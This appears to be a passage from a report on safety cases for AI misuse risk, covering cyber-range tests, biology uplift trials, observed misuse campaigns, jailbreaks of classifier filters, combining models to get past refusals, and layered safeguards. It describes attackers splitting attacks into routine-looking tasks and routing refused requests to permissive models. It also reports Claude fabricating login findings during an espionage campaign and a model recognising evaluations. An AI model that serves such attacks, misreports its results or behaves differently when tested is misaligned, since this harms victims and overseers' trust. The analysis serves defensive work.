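AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many connected steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and would take a person about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It never completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

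Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so the test barely examined the ability that the range was supposed to measure. For this reason, AISI was careful not to conclude that the model was unable to attack industrial systems.

By May, AISI had received a later version of the same model. It completed "The Last Ones" six times out of ten and "Cooling Tower" three times out of ten. The Decoder reports that partners had also received this stronger version.

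The difference on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of a real improvement, because two models that each succeeded 45 per cent of the time would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence. If AISI had made ten attempts in April, a model with a 30 per cent success rate would have failed all of them only about 3 per cent of the time.

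A developer who had claimed in April that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower" would therefore have been right about one checkpoint and wrong about the next, although both had the same name. AISI comments that notable jumps in capability can happen without the release of a new model. An inability claim has to specify the exact checkpoint, and the developer cannot assume that it still holds after an update.

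These tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A developer cannot use that uncertainty to argue that the model lacks this ability.

### What each side can do with the results

The York engineers can use test results in the general-purpose module if the module's author records how the testers got them. In GSN, the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts, the checkpoint and any fine-tuning would be context for the claim. An integrator could then see that the developer had tested the model without documents, or with a simpler scaffold than the one in the laboratory assistant. The developer can establish that the model failed these tasks under these conditions, but the module's author would still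 need to argue from that result to the York pattern's top claim.

An inability argument is still defensible for a model that is well short of the dangerous ability. The best evidence would be that the model failed much easier tasks, even after fine-tuning on good demonstrations of them, when tested by people who had already recovered hidden abilities from other models. A developer with this evidence could reasonably claim that an ordinary criminal would do no better than the testers.

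This supports arguing only about deployed systems, since it is safer to assume that the model will explain any synthesis than to rely on a limit that testers may have misjudged. It is also easier to test what the laboratory's employees could get the deployed assistant to do. They can't fine-tune its model or change its scaffold, and the integrator can limit the number of questions per login. Testers can reproduce those conditions almost exactly. They would still have to think of the prompts that a determined employee might try, but they would not have to allow for every possible harness, because the result would apply only to that assistant.

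A much larger version of Taylor and colleagues' contest would settle the disagreement. Some of the models would lack an ability, while others would have it and hide it in ways the testers did not know about. Some tasks would be open-ended, and the testers could practise only on proxies. They would have to commit to an upper limit for each model before anyone revealed its real performance. If no model exceeded its limit in 59 trials, the same formula would put the testers' failure rate below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Developers would then have good grounds for inability arguments about models like those in the contest. If several models exceeded their limits, the York engineers and the advocates of a developer's case would have to stop relying on inability for any model that came close to a dangerous capability.

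## Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm through misuse

Even if tests prove that the model behind the laboratory assistant can explain how to make a toxic agent, several other things must happen before misuse leads to harm. Someone has to want the agent, get useful help from the model, find whatever else the work requires, do the work correctly, and get past everyone who might stop them. A safety case that goes straight from a test result to a poisoning leaves out these steps.

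### The chain from capability to harm

| Link | In the laboratory example | Who can supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An employee wants to poison someone | Hardly anyone in advance, though the laboratory knows its staff best |
| Access | He has a login, or can reach the model another way | The integrator for the assistant, the developer for its own chat service and the weights |
| Useful help | The model tells him something he could not easily have found elsewhere | The developer, from tests and from trials with people |
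| Other resources | He has materials, equipment, money and time | The laboratory and its suppliers |
| Execution | He does the work correctly and no supervisor notices | Researchers who run trials in similar settings |
| Failure of outside defences | Suppliers, police and doctors do not stop him or limit the harm | Mostly public bodies |

A module about the model can provide a good deal of evidence about useful help, some about access, and very little about the other factors. Refusals, filters and account checks also affect access and help.

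The links multiply. Suppose that *N* people a year have the intent, the access and the resources, that each has a chance *s* of completing the task, and that outside defences fail with probability *d*. The expected number of poisonings a year is

*N* × *s* × *d*

This example uses invented figures of 20 people, a *d* of 0.5, and a model that makes success 1.4 times as likely. If the 20 are beginners who would succeed 1 per cent of the time without the model, it adds 0.04 poisonings a year, or one every 25 years. If they are trained chemists who would succeed 10 per cent of the time, it adds 0.4 a year, or two every five years. A developer could measure the factor of 1.4, but would also need to know who the users were to tell which result applied.

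The formula oversimplifies because one model can affect several links at once. A user might ask it about equipment or avoiding attention as well as chemistry. Easy help might also encourage people who would otherwise have given up, which would raise *N*.

### Uplift and its comparison

Uplift can only be measured against a stated baseline. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare a model with public tools alone, which in their study meant the internet through an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Google DeepMind also includes a comparison when it describes one capability as the ability to significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats "compared to other means". Habli and colleagues, who quote this description, remark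 that it already gives the model a role in a larger system, as something like a public source of knowledge or a search tool. So even a capability claim that mentions no product can depend on assumptions about the kind of user and the setting.

The choice of comparison can also hide a trend. If each developer compares its new model with what is already available, including last year's models, every release may look harmless. Yet ten releases that each improve a poisoner's chances by 10 per cent would together multiply them by about 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without a language model, would show the whole increase. A developer could report both figures, because the smaller one is still the right measure of what a single release adds.

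### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

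An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to ordinary internet access and 77 to internet access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone took a short course in using language models. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

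The study's preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task, although the model group did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant.

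Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5 per cent. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

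Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the model group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second week and the eighth. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

### What nine completions can show

Nine completions are too few for the difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent to prove that the models were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

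Before the trial, the researchers assumed completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. In both cases, the rate with models is slightly more than double the rate without them, and the trial's interval still includes that ratio.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent. By a standard approximation, a trial would need around 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

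The trial is more informative about the absolute completion rate. Four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, well below the 27 per cent that the forecasters expected. A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that beginners with mid-2025 models rarely finished such work in eight weeks, but not as evidence that those models gave no uplift.

The result is harder to apply to a real attacker. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project, so an outsider starting from nothing would probably do worse. An employee in the laboratory example might do much better, because a lack of practical skills held the beginners back and he has spent years acquiring those skills. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

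### Other ways of measuring uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect with models of a similar generation. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

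The figures 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because accuracy on a set of problems and success at practical work are different measures. But the models were similar enough that most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Good advice seems to help less when the user then has to do something difficult by hand. Zhang and colleagues' design may be the better guide for cyberattacks, because that work is done at a computer.

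Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, recruited people with a little relevant education, gave each one an attacker's persona and a scenario meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and asked for a plan. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan scored it for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains, the radiological. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making people measurably better at planning than a search engine would.

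Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the second, to find out whether the model helped people improve an existing plan. No group revised its plans with a search engine alone, so any improvement could come partly from the extra day. This problem does not affect the comparison between people who had the model from the start and people who planned without it.

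Few developers had published trials like these before 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists one trial, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two trials. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, people who used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. The average was 6.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Since people did worse with the newer Opus, a difference of one error may well be noise. These figures also compare models with each other, so they don't measure uplift over a search engine. In the second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, the assessors found no plan that was both highly uplifted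 and likely to succeed.

By June, Anthropic had judged its newest model, Claude Mythos 5, to be below the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but the system card described this as a much less clear judgement than before. The company thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Trials with beginners reveal little about that risk, because a well-resourced group already has specialists and equipment. A relevant trial would have to compare experts who have the model with experts who don't, and would need other experts to mark the results.

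Such trials are also slow. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a response to Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, warns that slow evaluations that depend on expert judgement may become impractical or outdated as models improve. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then the same companies had released newer models.

### Misuse that developers have observed

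Trials measure what volunteers can do when someone asks them to try. Developers can also look at what people have tried without being asked.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

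The group supplied the intent, the money and the software that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. Claude still overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The report shows that the capability led to real intrusions, but without a control group it can't show how large the uplift was. A state-backed group could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, perhaps more slowly or with more staff.

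Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In this report, uplift means how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. In one case of considerable harm, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

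In other cases, a step between capability and harm failed or was unclear. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. The report's biological cases involve working scientists whose research could be used for medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

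In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent of the account holders used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered. The analysts rated 33 per cent as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

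Guru and colleagues add their scores because they want to notice someone who has built working malware even if they know of no victim. This is sensible for a team deciding which accounts to investigate, but the ratings are not estimates of the chance of harm. Cyber risk formulas traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. Someone writing a safety case needs this multiplied kind of risk, and should not treat the rise from 33 to 56 per cent as a rise in the probability of a successful attack.

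### Misuse that nobody has observed

These reports cover only people whom Anthropic caught. The company cannot see how people use other companies' models or published models that they run privately, and some of the people in its 2026 report hid their conversations by using services that retain no data. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is.

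Known cases of misuse are the share that investigators detect, and nobody knows how large that share is. If the number of known cases doubles, misuse may have doubled or investigators may have got better at finding it. For the same reason, a developer's report of no misuse is only weak evidence that its model is safe, though one well-documented case would refute a claim that nobody can misuse it.

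The number of undetected operations can be estimated by comparing two lists of detected ones, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two samples. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 30 operations that used its model, investigators working from the victims' side find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. The two lists contain 40 different operations, so about 20 have escaped both. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Careful attackers probably avoid both kinds of investigator, in which case the true total is higher.

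Such overlaps do occur. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and spreading malware through hotel wifi, which Anthropic also found in the activities of a Russian espionage group that used Claude. To produce an estimate, developers and security firms would have to compare their lists routinely. This way of estimating would work much better for cyberattacks, which often leave traces on the victim's computers, than for a poisoning that someone planned and abandoned.

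### Harm from several models together

Even if a developer shows that its model is safe when used alone, the model may still add to the risk of misuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that mostly does not. In one experiment, they tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program in response to a request that did not mention the flaw, and the weaker open model Llama 2 70B then inserted it. Together the two models succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, whereas Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most about 3 per cent and Claude alone never did.

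That was the largest gain of any pair. Another open model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help, so combining the models helped less when the weaker one was already fairly good at the task. Claude had written the problems, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The exact percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the method should still work because the capable model receives only harmless requests, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails.

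Anthropic's 2026 report gives examples of people using several companies' models together. One reseller platform sent the biology requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. This is cruder than the method Jones and colleagues used, because the other model received the whole request. The report does not measure how much combining the models added.

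A capability can also spread between models through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks even if those answers contain little about the dangerous subject, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. A developer whose safety case rests on safeguards would therefore have to consider whether others can copy the capability without them.

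In the laboratory example, an employee could ask the assistant ordinary questions about technique and take the answers to a private model that refuses nothing. If neither model alone could help him enough, the poisoning could still happen even if both developers had written correct modules about their own models. A developer could reduce this gap by letting its testers use the best openly available models alongside its own, but its claim would then hold only until another company published a better model. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers continue red teaming while a model is in use, because any new release elsewhere could create a new risk.

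### When the context of use decides

If a model gives no uplift to anyone, whatever their training and equipment, a claim about its capability is enough. A poisoning may still happen through the other links, but the model will not have made it more likely.

A capability claim also supports much of the argument about harm from misuse when the model can carry out most of an attack itself. An attacker whose model can run code and operate hacking tools needs little more than a computer and a target. It makes little difference whether he uses a product for chemists or one for lawyers, as long as it lets the model use those tools. Evidence of such a capability is therefore a good reason to require safeguards in every product that gives the model those tools, without waiting for each integrator to study its customers.

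Most help with chemistry falls between these cases, because the outcome depends heavily on what the user already has. Researchers could measure this dependence with a larger trial using harmless tasks of similar difficulty, varying whether participants had the model and, separately, whether they had training and equipment. If the model multiplied the success rate by about the same factor in every setting, the developer could measure that factor once for all its customers. If it helped trained people much more or much less than beginners, each integrator would need a result from a setting like its own.

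Comparing an effect between settings takes many more participants than detecting it in one. The researchers would therefore do better to score progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis, than to count the few people who finish. They should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. Even if the factor were the same everywhere, the integrator would still have to supply the success rate of people working without the model, because in the earlier calculation the same factor of 1.4 added ten times as many poisonings among trained chemists as among beginners.

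## How far safeguards against misuse can be relied on

If the model behind the laboratory assistant can help a trained chemist make the toxic agent, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards stop people from getting that help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also describes this change of argument.

### Where the safeguards are

| Location | Examples | Who can remove them |
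|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Refusals learned in training, dangerous texts left out of the training data | Refusals: anyone who can fine-tune the model freely |
| The developer's service | Filters on questions and answers, monitoring, identity checks, bans | The developer |
| The integrator's system | Staff login, guard program, supervisor, limit on questions | The integrator |

Habli and colleagues put claims about guardrails in the general-purpose module. That suits the safeguards in the first two rows, but the integrator's safeguards belong in the system argument because the developer may not know about them.

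Trained refusals stay with the model in every system that uses it, so a module about the model could rely on them if they were dependable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The safety instructions Anthropic uses on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but integrators write their own instructions and would not automatically get that benefit.

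Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights might work better than teaching the model to withhold it. But in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) say that how well filtering the training data works is an open question, because dangerous knowledge often has harmless uses too. They add that researchers have bypassed current methods of erasing knowledge after training.

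### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with filters that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes it as limited to vetted partners.

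Both products can share a capability claim, because the capability is in the weights. With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits for flaws in an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic reasoned similarly about alignment when it released the previous pair in June. It inferred that Fable 5's alignment would resemble Mythos 5's because they were the same underlying model.

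Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 need different safeguard claims. For Fable 5.1, the developer must argue that its filters stop members of the public who may be trying to get round them. For Mythos 5.1, it must argue that its vetting admits only trustworthy people and that nobody else can use their accounts. Even a thousand hours of attacks on the filters would provide no evidence about whether the vetting works.

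Fable 5.1's cyber filter uses a probe to examine the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filter fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. This is effectively an inability claim that depends on a safeguard, because it holds only where the filter fires. The tests measured capability, not how well an attacker could disguise a request.

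A third way to reach the model is through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Its safety depends partly on what it lets those customers do, so it needs its own safeguard claim.

The name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't identify a single configuration. Anthropic describes it in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, and some of the chemical and biological tests used an earlier version trained without refusals. An author who cites a result has to say which of these the testers used.

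Fable 5.1's filters might be a problem for the laboratory firm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the June version's filters covered chemistry as well as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. They would presumably trigger far more often in a product used only by chemists. If the new filters behave similarly, Opus 4.8 might answer some of the chemists' questions, perhaps including the one about hydrochloric acid, even though the firm tested its assistant with Fable 5.1. The firm could apply for looser filters, but it would then have to rely on a different safeguard claim.

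Safeguards in a developer's service can also change quickly. In June, iTnews reported that Anthropic would keep all users' data for 30 days to help detect new kinds of attack. By September, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company was promising to keep no data from enterprise customers until a new safeguard system was fully in place that autumn. A firm that had cited the 30-day policy in its safety case would have had to revise the case within about three months.

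### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

If a red team spends 1,000 hours attacking a filter and gets three dangerous answers, a regulator still can't tell how many poisonings to expect. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, describe how a hypothetical developer could estimate that number. Their paper is later than *Safety Cases* and works through one argument in detail.

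The developer asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, in any order and wording they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

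Account bans need a separate test, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells the red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on how long a second team takes to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves from the two tests and extrapolates from them.

The next step is an "uplift model", which treats safeguards as a cost in time that makes some attackers give up. The expected annual harm is

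R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards delay success:

*p*ₐ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵦ(*r*/*Q*)

The subscript *a* means with safeguards, and *b* means without them. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day without safeguards needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same person needs *E*(*r*) more days to get equally far, where *E*(*r*) comes from the red team's curves. The assistant's uplift is the harm expected with the protected assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant.

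This invented example simplifies the model by assuming that an attacker has no chance of success until a certain day and a 10 per cent chance after it. Twenty people a year try to make a toxic agent. Each needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards adds two days per answer, which is 120 extra days in total.

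| Situation | Days needed | People who would persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | 0.1 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.76 successes a year to 0.06. But if 15 per cent of attackers, rather than 5 per cent, would persist for 150 days, the uplift is 0.26, more than four times as high, with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues would get estimates of persistence from threat specialists, who have few known poisoners to study.

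#### The assumptions that carry the result

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent. This fails if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for any question, because it helps every attacker at once.

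Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears after release. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers need time to finish their work. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. A month would be too long for an attack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

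The argument also assumes that the model adds to the risk only by helping novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The employee in the laboratory example is not a novice, and he may need only a few answers to do the rest himself. The developer's safety case could therefore be sound and still not cover the person the firm is most worried about.

Red teamers also have to be at least as good as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues propose paying them for successful attacks, giving them no shares in the developer, and keeping them working after release with access to any jailbreaks that attackers could find or buy. An integrator could check most of these sensible precautions by reading the developer's contracts with its red team.

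Another claim is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by saying that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. iTnews reports that Anthropic has since found elevated signs that its June model recognises evaluations, so a developer would need newer evidence.

Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for several important claims, including the claim that the uplift model's estimates are cautious. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more helpful than having no model. Reviewers can at least use it to see which estimates to question, and persistence would be a good place to start.

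### What red teams have found

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the effort required had risen sharply. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

Taking seven hours to find a jailbreak is a large improvement, but it is still only one working day. In the uplift model, if the same jailbreak works for all 60 requests, finding it adds one day to a 30-day project and deters almost nobody. If the developer detects the jailbreak and repairs the filter within 24 hours, the attacker may have to find another after a couple of answers. A safety case therefore needs figures for detection and repair as well as the time to the first successful jailbreak.

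Anthropic's early tests of its filters show why red teaming has to continue after release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. By the formula for a run of failures, this result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6 per cent among similar people. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that refused fewer harmless requests. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The larger number of attackers may not fully explain the change, because the two versions were different, but a widely used model will face far more than 339 attackers.

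Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and that getting round the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. That finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. A weakness that yields one useful answer about chemistry might rank low on a scale designed for catastrophes and still give the laboratory employee enough help.

### Layers of protection and common causes

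No safeguard in these tests was reliable enough on its own, so developers combine several. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together make a robust defence. McDermid and his York colleagues also want layers, and their white paper on guardrails sets out how to define them. The University of York's announcement of that paper, *New white paper* (2024), asks whether the usual idea of guardrails is too simple.

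McDermid and colleagues write that engineers first try to prevent a harmful event, then make it less likely, and finally limit its consequences. They arrange the controls in a hierarchy so that safety never depends on just one. In the laboratory, the model might refuse a request. If it answered, a filter might block the answer, and the integrator's guard might stop whatever the filter missed. If all of these failed, locked cupboards would still make the answer harder to use.

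Layers also allow a useful target for incidents. One level of Google DeepMind's safety framework requires the developer to keep the number of incidents below a set limit. McDermid and colleagues object that for the most severe harms any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, since several others would still have to fail before anyone came to harm. For example, the laboratory firm could investigate every dangerous answer that passed the developer's filter and reached the firm's own guard.

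They warn that layers of safeguards may fail together. Their objection to AI advisers trained on the same data also applies to filters, since a model adapted to check another copy of itself may miss what that copy misses. Anthropic's two-stage cyber filter could have this weakness if the training examples for both stages left out some kind of request.

Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1³ of attempts, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a subject that none of their training data covered. That cause alone lets through 1 per cent of attempts. The remaining misses, 9 per cent for each layer, are still independent, so the total is

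0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

or about 1 in 93. The shared cause makes the combined protection more than ten times worse.

| Number of layers | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | Attempts that get through if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

A fourth layer adds almost nothing when misses share a cause. The developer would do much better to make the three existing layers less alike. If only one miss in 100 shared a cause, three layers would let through about 1 in 500.

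#### Comparison with a target of one in a million

To compare a success rate of 1 in 93 attempts with the target that conventional engineers may have to meet, one unsafe failure in a million hours, we need to know how often people try. The laboratory firm in the earlier example expected one serious attempt every ten years across all its customers. At 1 in 93, one would succeed about every 930 years, or roughly eight million hours, which is better than the target. If a developer with the same three layers faced 1,000 serious attempts a year, about 11 would succeed, or one every 800 hours.

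The severity of the harm matters too. One failure in a million hours might be tolerable for a machine that could injure its operator, but not for a chemical agent that could kill hundreds of people.

Unlike worn valves, attackers also learn from failure. Someone who could make 100 independent attempts against these layers would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through at least once. Limiting the number of questions or banning attackers quickly may therefore reduce the risk more than slightly improving a filter. Once an attacker has found a method that works, the average failure rate no longer describes the risk from that attacker.

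### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter, monitor or repair other people's copies, and users can fine-tune those copies to stop refusing harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues' safety case does not cover this situation. They mention that a developer could instead argue that a model makes society more resilient. In their formula, greater resilience would reduce the harm from a successful attempt or the chance of success, but not the time attackers have left.

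A developer that controls no safeguards has to fall back largely on an inability argument, which must allow for the worst that anyone could do by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI tried to measure this worst case before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises.

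The resulting gpt-oss models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results support publishing the weights much better than a test of the model's refusals would have. But they show only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods, and published weights remain available as fine-tuning and tools improve.

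Filtering the training data may provide a safeguard that still works after a model's weights are published. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone in a laboratory might restore what the filtering had removed by giving the model the protocols.

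### When an integrator can rely on a developer's safeguards

An integrator could reasonably rely on a developer's safeguards if the developer had tested the configuration that the integrator rents, through the same interface and with similar documents and tools. The red team should include people with the skills of the integrator's users, which for the laboratory means trained chemists. The results should include how long the chemists needed to get each useful answer.

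The claim also has to cover harm on the scale that the safety case addresses. Anthropic judges that its protections make the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe low, though "still not negligible". A government can use that judgment, but the laboratory firm can't use it to estimate how likely an employee is to get help with poisoning one person. The firm would need a separate claim about smaller harms or would have to add its own protections against them.

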